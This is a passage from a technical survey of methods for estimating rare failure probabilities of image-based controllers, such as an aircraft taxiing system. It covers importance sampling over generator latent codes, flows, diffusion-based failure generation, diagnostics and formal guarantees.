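Consecutive codes in such a chain resemble each other, so the method needs more of them than if they were independent. With independent codes, the example would take about 3,800 per level, or 19,000 in all, for a 10 per cent error. A chain also rarely crosses from one kind of failure to another, so a rare kind can disappear at an early level if, by chance, few of its codes pass.

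Sequential importance sampling replaces the sharp thresholds with a series of gradually changing distributions, such as the smooth ones in the improved cross-entropy method. At each stage it weights the codes by the ratio of the new density to the old one, duplicates codes with large weights, drops those with small weights, and moves the resulting codes with short Markov chains. The product of the average weights from each stage is the estimate of P. Because each weight corrects for only a small change, the weights vary less than they would in a single step from the prior to the failure distribution.

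### Adapting only the directions that matter

If only a few directions of the latent space affect the failure, the proposal can equal the prior in all the others, which then cancel out of the weights. Uribe and colleagues find these few directions from gradients. They differentiate the logarithm of the smooth version of I(z) with respect to each number in the code, average the product of every pair of derivatives, and arrange the averages in a matrix. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions to adapt. In the threshold-4 example, every gradient points along *a*, so the method would find that one direction and learn a shift only along it.

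In the taxiing loop, the gradients must pass through the generator, the controller and the equations of motion at every step. If the tester can't differentiate one of these and the code has 128 numbers, they can instead run a few thousand random codes and fit a linear regression of the margin on the code. The regression finds a direction only if the margin changes steadily along it over the range that the random codes cover.

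Uribe and colleagues expect physical systems that smooth their inputs, such as heat spreading through a plate, to have few important directions. A neural controller may not smooth its inputs. If a run uses a new latent code for every frame, it also has at least one important direction for each frame in which the image matters, so the number of directions grows with the length of the run.

### Low-rank mixtures

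A low-rank Gaussian is a compromise between fitting a full covariance matrix and fitting none. Its covariance is σ²I + WWᵀ, where W has one row for each number in the code and only a few columns. The columns describe the directions in which the failures vary most, and every other direction gets the same variance σ². *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses mixtures of these Gaussians to cover several kinds of failure.

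The shared variance protects against the accidental narrowing described above because a maximum-likelihood fit sets σ² to the average variance of all directions outside W. With 1,000 typical failures and eight columns, that average is about 0.95 in the threshold-4 example, while a full matrix would have variances as low as 0.41. For the 921,600-number driving code, W with eight columns also needs much less storage, about 7 million entries instead of about 850 billion for a full matrix. But the mean still has 921,600 entries to learn, so a low-rank covariance alone doesn't make such a code manageable.

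### Treating length and direction separately

When the latent space has many dimensions, failing codes usually have about the same length as other codes and differ mainly in direction. Gao and Karniadakis report that Papaioannou, Geyer and Straub proposed a family of distributions in 2019 that uses this fact. Each code is a product z = r · u, where the length r and the direction u, a vector of length 1, are drawn separately.

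The length has a Nakagami distribution, with density proportional to

r^(2m − 1) · exp(−m r² / Ω).

The length of the latent code has a Nakagami distribution, which matches the prior exactly if m = d/2 and Ω = d. The direction u has a von Mises–Fisher distribution, with density proportional to exp(κ μ · u), which concentrates directions around μ. With κ = 0, all directions are equally likely, as under the prior. In 128 dimensions, one component of this family has 130 parameters, compared with 8,384 for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

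In the threshold-4 example, typical failing codes have a length of about 12 and point about 70 degrees away from the failing direction, compared with about 90 degrees for an ordinary code. A κ of about 51 reproduces this angle. The component in the failing direction then averages 4.2 and varies by about 1, much as it does under the hand-built proposal.

Gao and Karniadakis add a second length distribution with a much heavier tail, which they use mainly in the early batches, and remove unnecessary components from the mixture. In a two-dimensional test with two opposite failure regions and a probability of about 8 in 10¹¹, their average estimate over 50 repetitions was within 0.1 per cent of the true value, with a spread of 5.5 per cent. The existing method was off by 23 per cent on average. But they say the heavy tail offers little benefit in high dimensions, because failures lie on the same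 thin shell as everything else. For latent codes, removing unnecessary components is probably the more useful change.

### Surrogate models

When each run is very slow, a tester can train a fast approximation of the margin, called a surrogate, and use it to decide where to sample. Renganathan and Booth use a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the margin at a new code from the results at nearby codes and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. Their method converts the prediction into a probability of failure at each code, then multiplies that probability by the prior density to approximate the ideal proposal. It also mixes in some codes from the prior, in case the surrogate has missed a region.

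Many earlier methods use most of their runs to train the surrogate and then need new ones for the estimate. Renganathan and Booth use the same runs for both. If batches came from different proposals q₁, q₂, …, they divide the prior density by the mixture ν₁q₁ + ν₂q₂ + …, where each ν is that batch's share of all the runs. A code that was unlikely in its own batch then doesn't get a huge weight if another batch could easily have produced it. They aim for accurate estimates from hundreds of runs instead of thousands.

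Errors in the surrogate make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as I(z) always comes from a real run and not from a surrogate prediction.

A Gaussian process is unlikely to work directly on long latent codes, because it predicts from nearby points and random long codes are far apart. It makes more sense to find a few important directions first and train the surrogate on those.

### Normalizing flows as proposals

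A normalizing flow can represent curved and irregular groups of failures that a few Gaussians would miss, and it still gives an exact density for every sample. The flow would be separate from the image generator. It turns simple random numbers into latent codes that tend to cause failure, and the generator turns those codes into images.

Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, pass several Gaussians through one shared flow. Training uses a smooth version of the threshold to move the mixture gradually towards the failures. The training objective also rewards distance between the Gaussians, so that they don't all converge on the same failure. Training doesn't need gradients of the simulation.

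One of their tests resembles the threshold-4 example. It has the same linear term, with the failing direction spread evenly over all the numbers in the code, but adds steep nonlinear terms that make most of the failing codes safe. This lowers the failure probability to between 3.4 and 3.7 in 10 million. The table shows the spread of the estimates over 100 repetitions.

| Dimensions | Flow mixture | Subset simulation |
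|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0% | 23.4% |
| 200 | 10.3% | 25.0% |
| 300 | 13.0% | 25.5% |

Each flow estimate took 72,000 runs, 70,000 of them for training. Plain sampling would need about 800 million runs to match the spread at 100 dimensions. Once trained, the flow is nearly as efficient as a proposal built with knowledge of the answer. About 700 runs from the trained flow would give a 10 per cent error at 100 dimensions, compared with about 3,400 at 300 dimensions. The number of runs needed therefore rises with dimension, and a video model's noise has far more than 300 dimensions.

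The comparison probably overstates the flow's advantage. Helal and Elvira tuned and ran all the methods themselves, and subset simulation did surprisingly badly with 50,000 codes per level. If a tenth of the codes passed each level, independent samples would have given a spread of about 3 per cent. The chains must therefore have moved very slowly, and a better way of moving them might have removed much of the flow's advantage.

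During training, their method also draws some samples from a very wide distribution to discover new failures. The final estimate uses only the learned mixture, so it lacks the upper limit on weights that mixing in the prior would provide. A tester who adopts the method could easily add the prior to the mixture.

### Diffusion models that generate failures

Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate failures directly. In their tests it generates disturbances such as sensor errors, but a sequence of latent codes with a Gaussian prior has the same form. The method works like this:

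1. Draw disturbances from the prior, run the simulation and record each run's margin.
2. Train a diffusion model to generate disturbances that lead to a requested margin.
3. Request margins between zero and the current cut-off, and run the simulation with the results.
4. Lower the cut-off to the level that the closest 30 to 50 per cent of these runs reached.
5. Retrain on all the runs so far that are below the cut-off, and repeat from step 3 until the cut-off reaches failure.

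Their largest test used an F-16 fighter with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. Each sample consisted of errors in six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, or 1,200 numbers in all. They compared the generated failures with 1,000 real ones found by plain sampling. Coverage is the share of real failures that have at least one generated sample close by.

| Method | Samples that fail | Coverage of real failures |
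|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 69% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy with two Gaussians | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.2% |

In the lunar lander test, adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate, 91 per cent, but covered only 3 per cent of the real failures. A search for the most likely failure can therefore find failures reliably but return almost the same one every time.

The 69 per cent failure rate applies to samples from the diffusion model. Under the prior, the aircraft fails in about 1.1 of every 10,000 runs, an estimate that comes from 10 million runs of plain sampling because the diffusion model supplies no weights. Training also doesn't correct for drawing the later samples from the model instead of the prior, so the mix of failures could drift away from the true one. The high coverage is good evidence that the method missed no large group of failures in this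 test, but a tester with a new system has no set of 1,000 real failures to compare against.

### When a learned sampler can give a probability

To turn generated failures into a failure probability, the tester must evaluate q(z), the density with which the sampler produces each code. Gaussian mixtures and the length-and-direction family each have a formula for q(z). For a flow, q(z) can be computed exactly from how much the flow's mapping changes volume.

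A diffusion model with a deterministic sampler is also reversible in principle, but the change in volume accumulates over the denoising steps. Programs usually estimate this change with random numbers, and small errors matter because the weight depends exponentially on log q. If the error in log q averages zero with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the estimated failure probability is about seven times too high.

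The sampler in Delecki and colleagues' method adds fresh noise at every step, so many noise paths can lead to the same code. The density q(z) is the sum over all of these paths, which nobody can compute directly. An estimator can instead weight each whole path by a ratio. The numerator is the prior density of the final code times the density of a fixed process that adds the noise back, and the denominator is the density with which the sampler produced that path. The estimate is unbiased, but its weights vary at least as much as weights based on q(z), and often far more.

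It is more practical to use the diffusion model only to find failures, then fit a low-rank mixture or a flow to them and mix in some of the prior. The tester draws new codes from this fitted proposal, runs the simulation on each and computes the weighted average. If the diffusion model's failures are slightly wrong, the proposal is less efficient, but the weights still correct for the error.

The weights are valid only for codes sampled from q. If a tester discards some samples before computing the average, for instance because their images look unrealistic, the remaining codes no longer follow q, but the weights still use its density. To exclude such failures from the probability, the tester should set I(z) to 0 for them and still count them in N.

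## Checking a failure-probability estimate and saying what it refers to

Repeated runs of an importance-sampling method can give almost identical estimates of a failure probability that are all far too low. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, where they sampled latent codes much as a tester would with an image generator.

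### An error that repeated runs did not reveal

Their normalizing flow generates the outcomes of simulations, such as a robot's position and heading, instead of images. The method works like this:

1. Run many ordinary simulations and train the flow to turn standard Gaussian codes into outcomes with the same distribution.
2. Collect some failed outcomes and run the flow backwards to get their codes.
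3. Fit the smallest ellipsoid that contains these codes. From here on, a code counts as a failure if it lies inside the ellipsoid. Each kind of failure gets its own ellipsoid.
4. Find a proposal with the cross-entropy method or sequential importance sampling, using the distance to the nearest ellipsoid as the margin.
5. Use importance sampling with this proposal to estimate the chance that a code lies inside an ellipsoid.

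For comparison, they ran both sampling methods directly on the outcomes. They tested a robot that may reverse its turn partway, a racing car drifting round a corner, and an F-16 that pulls itself out of a dive. The table gives the average error of the estimated failure probability and its standard deviation over repeated trials (20 for the F-16, 100 for the others).

| | Robot | Racing car | F-16 |
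|---|---|---|---|
| Variables | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Failure probability | 0.72% | 0.62% | 0.43% |
| Cross-entropy on codes | +48.0% ± 7.5 | −4.0% ± 1.1 | −61.5% ± 0.1 |
| Sequential sampling on codes | +47.9% ± 11.8 | −3.6% ± 3.2 | −61.4% ± 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy on outcomes | −53.9% ± 27.2 | −1.0% ± 66.1 | −100.0% ± 0.0 |
| Sequential sampling on outcomes | +5.8% ± 14.7 | +6.0% ± 28.0 | −99.9% ± 0.3 |

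For the F-16, working with codes improved the estimate, since sampling the outcomes directly missed nearly all of the failure probability. But the estimate was still 61.5 per cent too low, with a spread of only 0.1 per cent across repeated trials. A tester who saw only those trials would have trusted it, especially since a different algorithm gave almost the same answer.

The two algorithms used the same flow and the same ellipsoids, so the error probably comes from one of these. An ellipsoid drawn around known failures usually includes some safe codes as well, which would explain the overestimate for the robot. For the F-16, Kruse and colleagues fitted the ellipsoids to a small subset of the training data, so the ellipsoids may have missed part of the failure region. The codes sampled by cross-entropy came close to only 59 per cent of the real F-16 failures, compared with about 80 per cent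 for the other two systems. The flow may also assign too little probability to failures.

They suggest replacing the ellipsoids with smaller ones that fit inside the failure region. This could help with the robot, but smaller ellipsoids can only lower an estimate, and the estimate for the F-16 is already too low. It seems safer to turn each sampled code back into an outcome and check directly whether it is a failure, though any error in the flow would remain.

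The failures in these tests were also common enough for plain sampling.

| | Robot | Racing car | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain runs for a 10 per cent error | 14,000 | 16,000 | 23,000 |
| Samples used by cross-entropy on codes | 4,560 | 29,900 | 300,000 |
| Simulations used to train the flow | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

The samples in the middle row need no simulation, because the tester only checks each code against an ellipsoid. Training the flow does need simulations, and the million F-16 runs used for it contain about 4,300 failures. Counting those failures gives the failure probability to within about 1.5 per cent. The flow could still be worth training if the tester reuses it for many definitions of failure, one of the advantages Kruse and colleagues claim. If only one run in a million failed, a training set of the same size would contain about one failure, and the flow's probability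 for the failure region would be mostly guesswork.

### Estimates for controllers that use images

These systems had 3 to 12 variables and no camera, so the results may not carry over to image generators. *Variational autoencoder with weighted samples for high-dimensional non-parametric adaptive importance sampling* (2023) leaves Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture proposals out of its high-dimensional tests because they perform so badly there.

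Nobody seems to have published a failure probability for a controller over the latent codes of an image or video generator. The nearest work falls short in different ways:

- Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, tested two racing controllers that steer from images, but the randomness was in 24 numbers that shape the track.
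- O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, estimated the accident probability of a complete driving system, including its learned perception. They varied the behaviour of the traffic, and needed 2 to 20 times less computation than plain sampling.
- *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) estimates how likely a tropical cyclone is at a place such as Miami in October. It steers a diffusion model towards cyclones and weights each generated weather map by its unsteered density divided by its steered density. This is the same correction, applied to something much like an image, but there is no controller.
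- Seo and colleagues searched video noise for rare driving events and matched the requested event better than the best of 40 random videos did. They scored the match, which doesn't indicate how often such videos occur.

### What the weights can show

The cheapest checks use only the importance weights. The effective sample size is

ESS = n / (1 + cv²),

where n is the number of weighted samples and cv is the standard deviation of their weights divided by the mean. *Importance sampling for weighted binary random matrices with specified margins* (2013) describes it as a rough diagnostic. For a failure probability, the tester should compute it over the failing runs only. The relative standard error is then about √(1/ESS − 1/N), where N counts all the runs.

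In the threshold-4 example, the hand-built proposal gives about 82 effective failures in 450 runs, for an error of 10 per cent. If the tester included the passing runs, the theoretical value would be one effective run in nine million. This low value is not a problem, because the proposal deliberately avoids ordinary codes.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that a small estimated error can't prove that the estimate is right. The estimated error comes from the same weights as the estimate, so both are too small if the rare, enormous weights haven't turned up yet. In an example with 100 coin tosses, the estimated error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, wrongly suggesting that the estimate had settled.

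They also show that the number of runs needed is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method tries to minimise. For the threshold-4 proposal with a variance of one half in the 127 irrelevant directions, e^D is about a billion, though the number actually needed could be thousands of times larger or smaller. The estimate eventually converges despite its infinite variance, but plain sampling would probably converge much sooner.

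A tester usually can't calculate D, so Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check. The tester divides the largest weight by the sum of all the weights, averages this share over several batches, and accepts the sample size if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. With the failing runs of the hand-built proposal, the share is about 0.024 after 450 runs and falls below 0.01 after about 1,060.

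Neither check can detect a failure region that the proposal never reaches. Suppose the controller fails when *a* is above 4 or below −4, so the true probability is 6.3 in 100,000. A proposal centred at 4 draws a value below −4 about six times in 10¹⁶. The weights look excellent, but the estimate is half the true probability. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own check, in which one item has half the target probability but the proposal almost never draws it.

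### Restarts from different proposals

Repeating the whole estimate from another starting proposal provides a further check. If the two results differ by much more than their estimated errors, at least one is wrong.

Agreement is harder to interpret. In the two-sided example, a restart centred at −4 gives 3.2 in 100,000, the same as the original, but each estimate misses half of the failures. To notice this, the tester has to compare the failing codes as well as the totals. Pooling the two sets of runs then fixes the estimate if the tester divides by the mixture of both proposals, as Renganathan and Booth do.

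Restarting with a new random seed can't reveal errors that every run shares, and the F-16 trials all used the same flow and the same set of ellipsoids. To look for shared errors, a tester might start from a different set of known failures, use subset simulation in place of the cross-entropy method, or repeat the estimate with a retrained generator. If retraining changes the result, the probability depends on incidental details of the generator.

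### A less rare event

The tester can also relax the definition of failure until plain sampling becomes practical, then estimate the probability of this more common event with both plain sampling and the method being checked. For the taxiing aircraft, this could mean counting runs that go more than 6 metres from the centre line instead of 10.

In the two-sided example, relaxing the threshold from 4 to 2.5 raises the true failure probability to 1.24 per cent. A tester would then see about 99 failures in 8,000 plain runs, while a method that finds only one side predicts about 50. The F-16 threshold doesn't need relaxing, because 23,000 plain runs would contain about 100 failures, compared with the 38 the estimate predicts.

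Sinha and colleagues checked their estimates at a range of thresholds. Their two racing controllers had nearly the same average reward, 903 and 899, but the probability of a reward of 150 or less was about 2.5 in 100,000 for one and 0.95 in 100,000 for the other. With the same number of runs, plain sampling had a relative error of about 100 per cent for both, and their method had errors of about 48 and 35 per cent. Even their reference values are uncertain, because they come from 2 million plain runs of up to a minute each, which works out at only about 50 failures for one controller and 19 for the other.

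This check works best when the rare failures are more extreme versions of the common ones. If the controller instead fails by suddenly following a line of tar off the runway, such runs may be just as rare at 6 metres as at 10, and most of the runs that reach 6 metres would be harmless drifting.

### Searching for missed failures

The last check is to look for failures that the proposal can't produce. The search methods described earlier help here, because a search can find a counterexample without sampling correctly. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adaptive stress testing and the diffusion method of Delecki and colleagues both found failures of a commercial self-driving truck where plain sampling had found none. The study then used principal component analysis to identify the sensor-noise pattern the failures shared, which also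 helps a tester tell whether a new failure is a known kind.

The search for failures should not rely on the same assumptions as the proposal distribution. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* attributes the cross-entropy method's poor coverage in one scenario to its Gaussian proposals, which could not represent widely scattered failures as the paper's diffusion model could.

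For each new failure, the tester computes the weight p/q that it would have had in the estimate. In the two-sided example, a failure at *a* = −4.2 has a weight of about 6 × 10¹⁰, while no failing run in the original estimate could have a weight above 0.0003. A weight that large means the proposal would almost never sample that kind of failure. The check should use typical failures, so the tester should first restore the random variation that a density-rewarding search removes from its codes. A large weight doesn't mean that the missed failures are common, so the tester has to add a component to the proposal and estimate the failure probability again.

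### Which images the probability describes

Even an exact calculation would give only the chance of failure under the generator's image distribution. That chance also depends on how the tester chooses starting states, how often the latent code changes and how the simulator moves the aircraft. A useful report would therefore include such conditions, for example "2 failures in 100,000 runs, with this version of the generator, a random start within 5 metres of the centre line, and one latent code per run".

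For a diffusion model, that description should include the sampler's settings. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) defines the failure probability over the images that the step-by-step sampler produces, which differ from the training data. Changing the number of denoising steps may therefore change the probability.

The gap between these images and real ones can easily exceed the failure probability. Total variation distance measures this gap as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between generated and real runs is 1 per cent and the estimate is 1 in 100,000, the real failure probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1.001 per cent, or up to about a thousand times the estimate.

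A distance of 1 per cent would be a remarkable achievement, because even the best possible judge would be right only 50.5 per cent of the time on a set of half real and half generated examples. People misjudged BigGAN's images 39 per cent of the time in the comparison mentioned earlier, and if half of those images were real, the distance was at least 22 per cent. The distance can also grow over a run. If it is 1 per cent at every step, given everything that has happened so far, it can reach 63 per cent for whole runs of 100 frames.

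This is a worst case, and the two distributions may differ mostly in ways that don't affect the controller. But the tester would have to show that, and the estimate provides no evidence about it. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and the real distribution can lead to overconfidence in the system.

Katz and colleagues measured how closely the taxiing generator could reproduce its training images. For each training image, they found the closest image the generator could make for the same aircraft state, and they reported the distribution of distances. This measure exposed a faulty version of the generator that seemed to produce only views between the painted dashes. A good result shows that the generator can make images like the training images, but not that it makes them as often as the camera would. The comparison is also limited to the 200 metres of runway where all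 the training images were taken.

### How long a code lasts

The failure probability can depend greatly on how long the conditions last. Suppose 1 per cent of codes make the controller steer the wrong way, and it takes five frames in a row with such codes to push the aircraft off the runway. The table shows the chance that five particular frames are all bad.

| How the code changes | Chance of five bad frames |
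|---|---|
| A new independent code for every frame | 1 in 10 billion |
| Each code has a correlation of 0.9 with the last | About 1 in 700 |
| One code for the whole run | 1 in 100 |

The middle row assumes that a frame is bad when one component of its code exceeds 2.33. Each new code is 0.9 times the old one plus √(1 − 0.9²) times a fresh random code. Each frame's code still has a standard Gaussian distribution, and a person looking at single frames could not tell the three rows apart.

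How often to redraw the latent code depends on what causes the bad frames. Low sun lasts for the whole run, a skid mark stays in view for a second or two, and electronic noise changes with every frame. A tester could hold some numbers in the code fixed and redraw the others, but only if the generator represents these causes with separate numbers.

Real footage gives better evidence, because the tester can run the perception network on recorded video and measure how long its errors last. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) uses this kind of information in a model of perception errors that replaces the camera and perception network. It notes that proposals over whole trajectories often don't produce the very rare failures that need a long series of errors, so it uses a proposal that depends on the current state instead.

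### Guarantees over a bounded set of codes

Testers can avoid some of these problems by proving that the controller is safe for every code in some set. The failure probability is then at most the share of the prior that lies outside the set. For a standard Gaussian code, that share can be large even if the set includes most values of each number. Suppose a code has 128 numbers and the set is a box that allows each to lie between −2 and 2. Each number falls in that range with probability 0.9545, so all 128 do with probability 0.9545¹²⁸, or 0.26 per cent. Proving that the controller is safe in this box would therefore show only that the failure probability is at most 99.74 per cent.

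| Range of each number | Share of the prior inside | Limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 0.26% | 99.74% |
| −3 to 3 | 71% | 29% |
| −4 to 4 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| −5.4 to 5.4 | 99.999% | About 1 in 100,000 |

These limits apply to a single code. With an independent code in each of 20 frames, the box from −4 to 4 contains only 85 per cent of the prior.

Widening the box makes the proof harder and lets in codes that the prior would almost never produce. The corners of the widest box are 61 units from the origin, while a ball that leaves out about the same share of codes has a radius of only 14.4. Verification tools like those Katz and colleagues used need sets with flat sides, so they can't use the ball directly. If the generator makes nonsense images near the corners, the proof may fail because of images that don't matter.

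With a uniform prior, the box can include every code. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, use codes of ten numbers, each between −1 and 1, and try to prove safety for every such code. Cutting the range to ±0.8, as Katz and colleagues did with two-number codes, would leave only 11 per cent of the prior's probability inside the box.

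They draw 2,000 random starting states and ask a verification tool to prove, for each one, that the vehicle stays safe for K steps. The proof allows any code at any step, so it covers every pattern of persistence. If V of the N starting states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the share of safe starting states is at least

V/N − √(log(2/δ) / 2N).

With 2,000 states and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is 0.030. Even if every state passed, the formula would guarantee safety for only 97 per cent of starts. A bound designed for the case of no failures gives 99.85 per cent from the same data, which still allows a failure rate of 150 in 100,000, far above 1 in 100,000.

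To extend the guarantee to real images, Ma and colleagues assume that for every state and every real environment, some code gives an image within distance ε of the real one. They tested this by searching for the code that best reproduced each test image. The average squared error fell quickly as they lengthened the code from 2 numbers to 64. But a low average doesn't show that every image has a close match. If the generator could not draw a skid mark that appears in one image in a thousand, the average would barely change. They acknowledge that their controllers and generators so far need small greyscale images and short codes.

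A controller with a formal guarantee can also fail just outside the conditions the guarantee covers. Sinha and colleagues tested a controller that others had proved would drive a simulated car up a hill from any starting position in a given range, starting at rest. When the car started with a small random speed instead, it failed 1.6 times in 100,000.

### Reweighting towards real images

If the generator makes some images too often and others too rarely, the tester can try to correct this with another weight, the density of real images divided by the density of generated ones. A classifier like the discriminator described earlier can estimate this ratio. Multiplying each failing run's importance weight by its ratio gives an estimate of the failure probability under real conditions.

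In practice, this method is least reliable for rare failures, where the tester needs it most. If the images that cause failure make up 1 in 100,000 real images, a set of 10,000 real images will probably contain none of them, so the classifier has to estimate the ratio without any real examples. Errors also compound because the ratios for all the frames in a run are multiplied together. A ratio that is 5 per cent too high in every frame makes the weight of a 100-frame run about 130 times too high. If the classifier picks up a harmless difference, such as a trace of image compression, the weights may vary so much that only a handful of runs have much effect on the estimate.

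Reweighting by a few conditions that the airport already records is more reliable. Suppose the controller fails once in a million runs by day and once in 10,000 at dusk. If 1 per cent of the generator's images show dusk, the estimated overall failure probability is about 2 in a million. If 10 per cent of real taxi runs take place at dusk, the corrected estimate is about 11 in a million. The tester needs only the share of real runs that take place at dusk and a separate failure estimate for each condition.

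This corrects how often dusk occurs, but not how it looks in the generated images. Neither kind of reweighting can add images that the generator never makes. If the generator was trained only on dry runways, no weighting of its output can give an estimate for rain, so the tester has to collect images of wet runways and retrain it.
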